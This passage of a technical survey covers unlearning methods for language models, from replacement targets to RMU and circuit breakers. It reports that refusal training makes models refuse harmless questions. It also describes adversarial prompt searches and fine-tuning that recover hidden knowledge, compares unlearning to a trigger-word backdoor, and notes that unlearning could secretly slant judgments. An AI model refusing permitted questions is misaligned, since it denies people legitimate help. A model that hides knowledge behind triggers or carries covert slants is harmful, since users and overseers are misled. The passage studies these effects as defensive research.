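Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify what the model should write in place of the unwanted text, so it may produce gibberish or a paraphrase of the forgotten fact. Another group of methods gives the model a target for each unwanted question, such as a refusal, an invented answer or a full set of next-token scores. Training then minimizes an ordinary prediction loss and has a natural stopping point. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) calls these methods convergence-based, as opposed to divergence-based.

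*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) proposes training the model on the generic prediction, the word that a model with no exposure to the books would predict next. It gives two examples of why lowering the probability of the original word isn't enough. If the text to forget has Harry introducing himself with "My name is Harry", penalizing the last word mostly damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is", which has nothing to do with the novels. If the text names Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely word.

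### The Harry Potter method

No such model was available, so Eldan and Russinovich estimated its predictions and trained on them:

1. They trained the original model further on the books. This reinforced model continues almost any text in a Harry Potter way. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the text points to the books.
2. They had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books and suggest a generic replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Harry" became "Jon". The final dictionary had about 1,500 entries.
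3. They ran the original model on the renamed text and the reinforced model on the real text, then combined the two sets of logits at each position:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{renamed}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{renamed}}),\qquad \alpha=5.$$

4. They fine-tuned the original model on the real text, using the token with the highest generic score as the label at each position.

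For example, the original model most often continues "Harry Potter studies" with "magic". The renamed version might be "Jon Baker studies". The logits below are invented.

| Next token | Original model, renamed text | Reinforced model, real text | Excess | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | −15.0 |
| law | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| art | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The label is "law". Renaming alone would have left "magic" with the highest score, perhaps because the rest of the passage mentions wands so often. Subtraction alone could also fail, because with the real name in both inputs, the original model might already score "magic" at 9.0, leaving no excess to subtract.

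The model now learns to write "law" after "Harry Potter studies", with the real name still in the input. This is meant to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, whereas merely swapping the names inside the network would leave the same facts available under "Jon". However, the label after "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is'" would be "Jon", which conflicts with the name earlier in the sentence, and early versions of the model did produce such inconsistencies. Eldan and Russinovich therefore excluded repeat appearances of a replaced name from the loss and lowered the scores of its replacements.

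The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour on a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, compared with 184,000 GPU-hours for the original training. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" in the example had dropped from 0.22 to zero, and the probability of "the" had risen from 0.09 to 0.57. The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and no general benchmark score fell by more than 2.6 points.

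In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) later tested the model on four-option questions about Harry Potter. It got 58.6 percent right, compared with 66.4 percent for the original model and 25 percent expected from guessing. So the method changed what the model wrote far more than what it could recognize. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that their prompts might miss remaining knowledge, and they released the model so that others could look for it. They also doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace.

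### Refusals and how they spread

A refusal is the simplest replacement answer. The "I don't know" method (IDK) pairs each forget-set question $x$ with a refusal $y'$ drawn at random from a list of 100 and minimizes the ordinary prediction loss, $-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)$. A stronger version uses the DPO loss, with the refusal as the preferred response and the true answer as the rejected one, to also lower the probability of the true answer.

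Both versions tend to make the model refuse harmless questions. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* attributes this to the similarity between the forget set and the retain set. Questions about different authors look much alike, so a model trained to refuse questions about one author also refuses questions about another. An ordinary retain loss doesn't prevent this because it only maintains the probability of the correct answer, which refusal training barely changes. A likely reason is that a refusal only needs a more probable first token than the correct answer has. The rest of the correct answer can stay as probable as before, given its opening words, even though the model never generates it.

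The paper's remedy is an answer preservation loss on retain-set questions, where $y$ is the correct answer:

$$L_{\text{AP}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The loss lowers the probability of the refusal $y'$ and raises that of the answer $y$, and its gradient has the weight $1/(1+(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_\theta(y'\mid x))^{\beta})$. With $\beta=1$, the weight is 0.01 when the answer is 99 times as likely as the refusal and 0.5 when the two are equally likely. The loss therefore protects the answer more strongly as the refusal becomes relatively more likely.

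The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by removing its knowledge of 20 real people and measuring utility on others. The original model scored 0.61. Plain IDK and two versions of DPO all scored 0.00, while IDK with answer preservation scored 0.53 and forgot roughly as much as plain IDK. The zeros overstate the gap, because utility is a harmonic mean here too, but the gap is real. It did not show up on MMLU, where both versions of IDK scored 0.62 and the original scored 0.64. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.34 with answer preservation and to 0.25 with plain IDK.

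Fan and colleagues likewise found on WMDP that aggressive training on refusals can harm utility. They recommend judging these methods by the answers the model writes, since one that refuses in conversation may still pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test.

### Plausible wrong answers

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna et al., 2024) argues that refusals are so unlike the model's normal answers that learning them requires drastic changes to the weights. Its method, AltPO, has the model itself write alternative answers with the facts changed. For example, given a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre and the true answer, the model writes five alternatives. AltPO then applies the DPO loss with each alternative as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one, and adds a retain loss.

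On the 10 percent task of TOFU, AltPO kept the original model's utility of 0.62 and reached a forget quality of 0.74. NPO had slightly higher utility, at 0.64, and slightly lower forget quality, at 0.68. The methods differed more clearly in their answers about the forgotten authors. GPT-4o mini judged whether these answers were sensible and consistent with the question, and AltPO scored 0.86 and DPO with refusals 0.65. NPO scored 0.20 in the main comparison and 0.52 in a second one, so its exact score is uncertain, but it was lower than AltPO's both times.

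Mekala and colleagues also tried training on the new answers without training the model to make the old ones less likely. Forget quality fell to about $10^{-12}$, although the model's answers read well. A model can learn to say "romance" and still assign a much higher probability to "historical fiction" than to other wrong answers. They note that this setup closely resembles Eldan and Russinovich's, which may help explain why the Harry Potter model still did well on multiple-choice questions.

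### Flat and lowered logits

Other researchers specify the target as probabilities, with no replacement text at all. A network with random weights has no knowledge of the forget set and gives every token roughly the same chance. *A Closer Look* uses this as the target, in a method often called MaxEnt because a uniform distribution has the maximum entropy, or uncertainty. For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a predicted distribution $P_t$ with entropy $H(P_t)$, the loss at each position is

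$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\log K-H(P_t).$$

The MaxEnt loss has a minimum of zero, so it can't diverge as gradient ascent does. In the test with 20 real people, MaxEnt with a retain loss forgot more than IDK with answer preservation and kept TriviaQA at 0.49, but its utility on other people was slightly lower, at 0.49. MaxEnt trains the model to produce incoherent text, which suits a developer who only needs the information gone. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) argues that flattening probabilities across the whole vocabulary is wasteful, and flattens only those of the top few candidate tokens.

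UNDIAL makes a smaller change. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, take the original model's logits $z$, subtract $\gamma$ from the logit of the token to forget, and train the model to match the result:

$$p_{\text{target}}=\operatorname{softmax}(z-\gamma\,e_{x_t}),$$

where $e_{x_t}$ is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. This is self-distillation, since the teacher is an adjusted copy of the student. A token with a probability of 0.9 drops to 0.31 with $\gamma=3$ and to 0.0004 with $\gamma=10$. The target never moves, so longer training doesn't push the model further.

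In a small GPT-Neo model, UNDIAL cut the overlap between the model's continuations and memorized text from 0.20 to 0.02. It also lowered a measure of how closely the model's writing resembles human text from 0.72 to 0.45. That is a substantial loss, but NPO lowered the same measure to 0.03 and caused less forgetting. UNDIAL's weakness is that it keeps all the other tokens in the same order, so the second most likely token becomes the most likely, and that may be "Hermione" or the first word of a paraphrase.

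### The original model as teacher

A language model can already imitate someone who doesn't know a subject. Gandikota and colleagues use this in a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). They run the original model on hazardous text with two different introductions, one attributing the text to a novice ($c_+$) and one to an expert ($c_-$). For text so far $s$ and next token $v$, the target is

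$$p_{\text{target}}(v\mid s)\;\propto\;p_0(v\mid s)\left(\frac{p_0(v\mid c_+,s)}{p_0(v\mid c_-,s)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.4 with no introduction, 0.1 with the novice introduction and 0.8 with the expert one. With $\eta=1$, its probability falls to 0.05 before rescaling. Words that are about equally likely with either introduction keep roughly the same probability. ELM trains small add-on matrices in the early layers to match the rescaled probabilities, and uses a retain loss on other text.

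ELM reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 71.3 to 32.2 percent, and on MMLU from 63.7 to 61.6 percent. A model trained with ELM scored 38.3 percent on the Harry Potter questions that the 2023 model answered well. ELM also lowered accuracy somewhat on harmless subjects close to the target, and the fluent answers it produces don't always make sense. For example, one model asked about vaccine research suggested that maybe "alphaviruses are alpha dominant".

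DUET, from Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, replaces the novice with a direct instruction. The teacher is the original model with a prompt $c$ telling it to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The student gets only the question $x$ and learns to match the teacher's logits $g_0$ at the first position of the answer:

$$L_{\text{DUET}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{k\in C_K}\ell\big(g_\theta^{k}(x),\,g_0^{k}(c,x)\big).$$

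$C_K$ contains the teacher's 1,000 highest-scoring tokens, and $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The same loss applies to general questions, where the instruction should make little difference, so DUET needs no separate retain loss. It also needs no answers to the training questions, and 100 questions were enough for the Harry Potter test.

The table shows Zhong and colleagues' results on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first two columns measure word overlap with the correct answers.

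| Method | 500 Harry Potter questions (lower is better) | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Refusal training | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| UNDIAL | 29.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Teacher (original model with prompt) | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |

DUET nearly matches its teacher, and its effect is harder to undo than that of a prompt. When a user's message cancelled the instruction, the teacher's overlap rose to 37.6, while DUET's rose only to 7.3. On WMDP biology, DUET cut another model's accuracy from 63.7 to 29.4 percent with no loss on MMLU, whereas refusal training left its WMDP accuracy at 64.8 percent.

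The comparison with refusal training is less decisive than it looks, because the results depend heavily on how hard the model is trained. Refusal training hardly worked here, but in the test with real people it made the model refuse almost everything. It is also unclear how well DUET preserves knowledge close to the target. The general questions have nothing to do with Harry Potter, and the cybersecurity teacher is instructed to refuse every question on computer security, including harmless ones. A student that copied this teacher faithfully would refuse questions on the whole subject, but its overall MMLU score would barely change.

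### False answers and telltale refusals

Invented answers can mislead people. The 2023 model describes Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director". *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists more of its output, including statements that J.K. Rowling didn't write the series and that no such series exists. Such errors may be amusing when they concern a novel, but a false answer about a private person could be worse than the truth. *A Closer Look* points out that others may believe the false answer, and the person may then have to reveal the facts to correct it.

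One reply is that retraining also leads a model to invent answers. When TOFU's retrained model answered questions about the forgotten authors, GPT-4o judged 74 percent of the answers to be hallucinations, so a method that imitates retraining will produce them too. Mekala and colleagues add that training on several alternatives lowers the model's confidence in each, from an average of 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten. They suggest that a filter could then withhold low-confidence answers.

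Refusals avoid false statements but give away what the developer removed. A model that guesses when asked about 180 fictional authors but declines to discuss 20 others largely reveals which ones it was trained to forget. Mekala and colleagues compared how clean each unlearned model's text was with that of the retrained model. Their test easily distinguished the refusal-trained model from the retrained one, with a p-value of zero to the precision reported, but not the AltPO model (0.92). Revealing what was removed is a problem for a privacy request, but much less so for hazardous biology, where a company has no reason to hide that its model won't help, and a plain refusal is more honest than a made-up protocol.

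In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) object to fixed targets in general. A refusal is the right target only if the retrained model would refuse, and a uniform target is right only if the retrained model would have no preference. Suppose a deleted news article and a retained encyclopedia both give a politician's birthplace as Lyon. The retrained model might still answer "Lyon" with a probability of 0.7. They prove that if the target allows that answer a probability of at most 0.05, an unlearned model that meets the target must differ from the retrained model by at least 0.65 in total variation, the largest gap in the probability the two models give to any set of answers. The objection applies less to AltPO and ELM, which compute a separate target for each question or passage, but neither method checks which facts the retained data still support.

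## Disrupting the model's internal representations

A model trained to give a different answer may still compute the true one internally, and rewording the question or making it multiple-choice can then bring it out. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead acts on the activations partway through the network. The network can be written as $g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the part up to some chosen layer and $g$ is the rest, which receives information about the prompt only through the output of $h$. If $h$ gave the same vector $v$ for every token of every hazardous text, the later layers would compute $g(v)$ for all of them, and their output could not depend on which virus the user asked about or how the question was worded.

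*Forget What Comes Next* defines a measure of how much an activation reveals about the next token and proves that RMU's forget loss, applied at the final layer, is an upper bound on it. Moving every activation to one point is therefore enough to remove that information, though more drastic than necessary.

RMU also needs only documents on the subject, not questions or replacement answers. But the argument depends on the early layers recognizing hazardous text in any form and on the activations for that text collapsing to a single point, and training achieves both only approximately.

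### How RMU works

Li and colleagues first draw a random vector $u$, with each entry between 0 and 1, and rescale it to length 1. This vector stays fixed throughout training. They then choose a layer $\ell$ and a scale $c$, and train the model to produce the vector $cu$ at that layer for every token of the forget set. With $h_\theta(t)$ for the current activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $|x|$ for the number of tokens in text $x$, the forget loss is

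$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\|^2\right].$$

The retain loss keeps the activations on other text close to $h_0(t)$, their values in the original model:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\big\|^2\right].$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}$, as in most unlearning methods. Training changes only the feedforward parts of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. These parts process each token separately, and Li and colleagues regard them as the place where a model encodes knowledge. Since the loss depends on nothing after layer $\ell$, training can skip the later layers, which saves memory. To remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, training alternates between updates on the two forget sets.

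A made-up example with two-dimensional activations shows the balance between the losses. Let $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $c=6.5$, so the target is $(3.9,\,5.2)$. Two hazardous tokens start at $(1,\,-1)$ and $(-0.5,\,1.5)$. Their squared distances from the target are 46.85 and 33.05, so the forget loss, which is the mean of the two, is 39.95. A harmless token starts at $(2,\,0)$, and its retain loss is zero.

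Suppose an update moves the hazardous tokens to $(3.5,\,4.9)$ and $(3.7,\,5.0)$. The forget loss drops to about 0.17. The distance between the two tokens shrinks from 2.9 to 0.2, so later layers can hardly distinguish them, and their lengths grow from about 1.5 to about 6. If the same update shifts the harmless token to $(2.1,\,-0.1)$, the retain loss is 0.02. With $\lambda=1{,}200$, the value used for Zephyr-7B, the retain term adds 24 to the total loss, which still falls from 39.95 to 24.17. If the harmless token moved twice as far, to $(2.2,\,-0.2)$, this term would be 96 and the total would rise.

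### The original results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to several models in 2024, including Zephyr-7B (7 billion weights) and Yi-34B (34 billion). The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 25. The last two columns cover the MMLU subjects closest to the forgotten material.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
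| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 84.0 |
| Yi-34B, after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 22.3 | 46.0 |

Earlier methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, left biology accuracy at 43.8 percent and cut the MMLU score to 51.2. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43 with SCRUB, but only to 7.10 with RMU. The scores on the 122 withheld biology questions fell too. Li and colleagues did not try to remove Zephyr's knowledge of chemistry, and its accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions stayed at 45.8 percent.

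The damage was concentrated in subjects close to the knowledge being removed. Zephyr's accuracy on introductory virology fell to the level of guessing, while its accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1 to 63.2 percent. If MMLU's 57 subjects all had the same number of questions, virology and computer security would account for about 0.8 of the 1.0 points Zephyr lost overall.

Part of the reason is the retain set, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered harmless biology papers and programming text for this purpose, but RMU worked better with retain text that was clearly unlike the forget set. The training data therefore contained little to distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

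They also tested whether the unlearned model retained knowledge that didn't show in its answers. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts got the original Yi model to answer two test questions in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

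*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why the search failed. The search chooses its next step by estimating how a change of wording would affect the output, and this estimate is close to zero when all wordings lead to nearly the same activation. The search therefore had nothing to guide it, so its failure doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. In fact, Li and colleagues found that further training on the forget set restored the cybersecurity score. Later work tries to fix this weakness by combining RMU with adversarial training.

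### Why the scale and the layer matter

The first version of the method, called CUT, moved activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, whatever the direction, so they replaced it with a random one. Larger activations probably help because each layer of these networks rescales its input to a standard length, so adding a large vector shrinks the original activation. For example, if an activation of length 1 gains a perpendicular vector of length 6.5, the original part has only about 15 percent of the standard length after rescaling.

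The best value of $c$ differs greatly between models. Li and colleagues used $c=6.5$ at layer 7 for Zephyr and $c=300$ at layer 15 for Yi. *REVS* (2024), which adapted RMU to erase single pieces of personal data, settled on values from about 0.16 to 1,000. For Llama-3-8B it used 1 for social security numbers and 1,000 for email addresses, but for GPT-J it used a larger value for social security numbers than for email addresses. There is no visible pattern in these values, so a developer has to search again for each new case.

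Dang, Pham and colleagues found one reason RMU can fail by keeping $c$ at 6.5 and applying the method to each layer of Zephyr in turn. It worked from layer 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 on. Activations tend to have larger norms in later layers. Where the norms started below $c$, they grew toward it and the forget loss fell. Where they already exceeded $c$, they didn't change and the loss never converged. The three layers RMU trains can probably add the same large vector to every hazardous token much more easily than they can cancel what earlier layers have added, which differs from token to token.

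Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the scale in proportion to the length of the original activation:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big\|h_\theta(x)-\beta\,\|h_0(x)\|\,u\big\|^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the average over the tokens of $x$. With $\beta=5$, the target is always five times as long as the starting point. In layers 11 to 31, this lowered accuracy by a further 15.6 percent on biology and 9.6 percent on cybersecurity compared with RMU.

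That comparison somewhat favors Adaptive RMU, because RMU had to use a scale chosen for layer 7. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy to 23.7 percent, compared with 28.8 for RMU, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy more, to 55.0 percent compared with 56.8. Adaptive RMU's main benefit is a shorter search, because developers don't need to find a new scale for every layer, though they still have to tune $\beta$ by hand.

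### Rerouting away from the original activation

A random target is not the only way to make an activation useless. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the new activation to be perpendicular to the original one. Their method, representation rerouting, uses the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

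$$L_{\text{reroute}}(\theta)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{h_\theta\cdot h_0}{\|h_\theta\|\,\|h_0\|}\right).$$

The loss needs no scale because length cancels out, and it can't fall below zero, so training doesn't go on to push the vectors in opposite directions. In the two-dimensional example, RMU's target $(3.9,\,5.2)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.57 with the second hazardous token's starting point. A token that reached the target would have an RMU forget loss of zero, but rerouting would keep turning it. During training, the weight on rerouting falls by half while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to the same level.

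Zou and colleagues tried other losses in the same setup. The RMU loss failed to converge. Drawing a new random vector at every step worked when the vector's entries were all positive but failed when they were centred on zero. This makes sense because only the positive vectors have a nonzero average, which gives the model a consistent direction to move in.

The aim was to stop a model from writing harmful text of any kind, so the training data were harmful responses rather than papers on one subject. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rerouting cut average compliance with harmful requests from 38.1 to 3.8 percent. This average covers requests made with and without attempts to get around the model's refusals. The MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. These are strong results for a safeguard, but they measure what the model writes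 under pressure, and a model with a low compliance rate could still score high on multiple-choice questions about the same subject.

*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) proves that rerouting is a special case of a triplet loss. A triplet loss compares two distances, moving a vector closer to one example and further from another until the gap reaches a set margin. Rerouting sets one of these distances to zero, so for harmful text the loss specifies an activation to move away from but none to move toward. The same analysis covers RepBend, a related method whose loss can fall without limit, much like that of gradient ascent, unless a margin is added.

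### Moving only the relevant features

RMU moves hazardous activations in every dimension, including those that harmless text also uses. This causes little conflict when the retain set is general Wikipedia text, but much more when it comes from the same field as the forget set. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, propose SRMU, which first estimates how much each dimension matters to the hazardous text. In its best version, the importance of a dimension is

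$$I=\log\left(1+\frac{v_f}{v_r+\epsilon}\right),$$

where $v_f$ and $v_r$ are its average activations on the forget and retain sets and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A dimension with averages of 3 and 0.5 gets an importance of 1.95, while one with an average of 2 on both sets gets 0.69. After dividing by the largest value, the importances are 1 and 0.36. SRMU multiplies each by a random sign, +1 or −1, and by a scale, and uses the result in place of $cu$. The second dimension's target is then only about a third as large.

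Chen and colleagues tested this on Zephyr with two kinds of retain set. In the harder one, the harmless text shared 20.8 percent of its words with the forget set for biology and 27.5 percent for cybersecurity. WMDP accuracy is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

| Method | WMDP, Wikipedia retain set | MMLU | WMDP, same-field retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
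| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With the Wikipedia retain set, the three methods differ little. With the same-field set, SRMU forgets clearly more than the others for a similar loss on MMLU. However, the model's 37.7 percent accuracy on the material it was meant to forget is still well above guessing, and it lost 6 points of general accuracy. Selecting features therefore reduces the conflict between related subjects but does not eliminate it.

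The importance map seems to matter most. Without it, the MMLU score fell to 51.7 even with the Wikipedia retain set, though forgetting was slightly stronger. Replacing the random signs with random values between 0 and 1, much like those in RMU's vector, changed almost nothing. A target of zero left WMDP accuracy at 53.9 percent, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that forgetting comes from making activations larger.

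### Trigger words and nonsense

RMU's forget loss treats every token of a hazardous document alike, and the three layers RMU trains must distinguish the text to disrupt early in the network. Certain words are an easy cue. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single word from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make an unlearned model malfunction. For instance, a history question that mentions influenza might trigger the same disruption as a question about engineering the virus.

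They compare this to a backdoor, which an attacker creates by poisoning training data so that a particular word changes the model's behaviour. In RMU, the forget set acts as the poisoned data, its words as the triggers and $cu$ as the response the model learns. On this view, unlearning teaches the model to hide the knowledge when a trigger appears rather than erasing it. They also find this problem in NPO and in DPO with refusals.

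They add a small amount of random noise to the activations of retain-set text during training. This trains the model to behave normally when its activations are slightly off, as they would be if a trigger word appeared in the question. They report much better answers to harmless questions containing such words, with forgetting and general performance preserved. The method adds little computation and works with all the forget losses they tried. It helps when the trigger word is incidental to the question, but it doesn't teach the model which questions about influenza are safe to answer.

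The other common complaint is that RMU produces nonsense when a question does concern the forgotten subject. Dang, Pham and colleagues attribute this to the model's low confidence. If the activation is $cu$ plus a small random error, the logits are the later layers' response to an input that never occurred in ordinary training, plus noise. They had the original and unlearned Zephyr models answer 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit for each of the first 30 tokens. After RMU, these values were lower and more tightly clustered.

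PINT, the method from *Forget What Comes Next*, is milder and lets an unlearned model give varied, sensible wrong answers, such as different occupations for a person it has forgotten. Zou and colleagues suggest handling the problem outside the model. Rerouting changes the activations so clearly that a monitor could detect it, stop the output and show a refusal message.

### Targets with a meaning

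A third option is to choose a target that corresponds to a useful behaviour. In *Beyond forgetting* (2026), Dang, Nguyen and colleagues test whether a model's activations contain a direction for a concept such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. They train a simple classifier to separate the activations of, for example, true and false answers, and use its weights as the concept vector $w$. Their version of misdirection uses the target $h_0+cw$, which is the original activation plus a large multiple of the concept vector.

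On Zephyr, adding the truthfulness vector to the model's representations of the biology and cybersecurity text cut average WMDP accuracy from 54.4 to 28.2 percent. It also raised the share of correct answers on one part of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 39.0 to 44.9 percent. Adding a random vector instead cut WMDP accuracy slightly further, to 25.6 percent, but left the TruthfulQA score nearly unchanged at 38.4 percent. MMLU accuracy fell by 3.5 points with the truthfulness vector and 2.5 with the random one.

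The vector for positive sentiment had a larger and less desirable effect. The original model correctly labelled 82.5 percent of negative film reviews. After unlearning, the model labelled only 43.9 percent of them as negative and mislabelled 44.9 percent as positive.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues note that a developer could use unlearning to make a model more honest or to slant its judgments unnoticed. Their results on film reviews, which are unrelated to viruses or hacking, also show that the changes spread well beyond the forget set despite the retain loss. MMLU scores barely reflect this. Such an effect is less likely to happen by accident with an ordinary random vector. They prove that in high dimensions, a vector drawn uniformly from all directions is very likely to be almost perpendicular to any given concept. With 4,096 dimensions, the size of Zephyr's activations, the chance of a cosine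 similarity above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than three in a billion. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to RMU's own vector, because its entries are all positive.

The experiment with $h_0+cw$ also weakens the original case for RMU. The target is just the original activation shifted by a constant, yet accuracy fell almost to chance. A model can therefore fail the test because its later layers can't use information that an earlier layer still passes on.

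Other recent variants choose targets meant to produce more suitable answers. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2025 method that moves the activations for hazardous text toward those for questions about invented things, which a model can't answer but can discuss coherently. Another variant, ReVa (2026), replaces the random vector with a refusal direction.

### Knowledge and toxic language

Misdirection at one layer doesn't work well for everything a developer might want to remove. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared unlearning hazardous knowledge with unlearning toxic language in four models of 7 to 8 billion weights. An objective like RMU's reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent. They also trained classifiers to detect toxicity at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the directions the classifiers learned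 mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5 with one another. The model represents toxicity differently from layer to layer, so suppressing it at one layer may leave it intact at another.

Their alternative acts on nine layers at once. With $w_i$ for the toxicity direction at layer $i$ and $h^i_\theta$ for the activation of the text's last token, the forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\sum_{i}\big(h^i_\theta(x)\cdot w_i\big)^2\right].$$

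It is zero when every activation is perpendicular to its layer's toxicity direction, and it does not constrain the other dimensions. This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 percent, depending on the model.

For hazardous knowledge, they kept RMU's random target but replaced the squared distances with cosine similarities, so that only direction counts. They also let training adjust $\lambda$. They compared methods by multiplying a forgetting score by an MMLU score, both corrected for guessing. The new version beat RMU on three models, with 0.43 against 0.40 on Mistral-7B, 0.33 against 0.30 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.35 against 0.28 on Olmo3-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.00 because general accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing, while RMU scored 0.29, no better than the original model.

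The three successes may be compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that the length of activations matters and their direction doesn't, despite seeming to contradict it. Zou and colleagues noticed that activations often grew much longer under their cosine loss too, although that loss doesn't reward length.

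## Finding and changing the parts of the network that hold the knowledge

RMU trains the same three layers whatever the subject, and Zephyr lost ordinary knowledge of virology along with the hazardous knowledge. A more precise method would find the weights that store the unwanted knowledge and change only those. If Carmen Montenegro's genre is stored in a few thousand weights that do little else, a developer could remove it with almost no harm to what the model knows about other novelists. The forgetting should also last, because none of the knowledge would remain for further training to restore.

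The best evidence for this view comes from *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers decided in advance where a model would store its facts. They split 1,200 invented people into six groups and trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on text about them. Text about each group could update only the 5 percent of eligible weights randomly assigned to that group. The forget set came from three of the groups. The researchers then ran GradDiff, a crude method, and let it change only the weights assigned to those three groups.

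On email addresses, this version of GradDiff caused slightly more forgetting than SimNPO and did less damage to retained facts and general performance. After further training on other people's data, its model also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses, although SimNPO did equally well on numerical fields such as phone numbers. The researchers measured how precisely each method targeted the right weights, using the probability that a weight from the right set scores higher for change than one from outside it. SimNPO got 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and GradDiff with the list got 0.915.

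The design makes it easier to remove facts precisely, because the facts to forget and the facts to keep are stored in separate weights. Ordinary training does nothing to separate them, and a real developer has no list of which weights hold which facts.

### Neurons, components and features

Most attempts to find stored knowledge look in the feed-forward layers. Leaving out some details of newer models, such a layer turns an incoming activation $x$ into

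$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,v_i,\qquad a_i=\phi(k_i\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ sends most negative numbers to roughly zero. Each pair of learned vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ works like an entry in a store. The key $k_i$ determines which inputs the entry responds to, and the value $v_i$ is what it adds to the activation. In a made-up case, one key might match activations for Montenegro's name, and its value might raise the score of "historical". Researchers can check what a value promotes by multiplying it by the matrix that produces the logits and listing the highest-scoring tokens.

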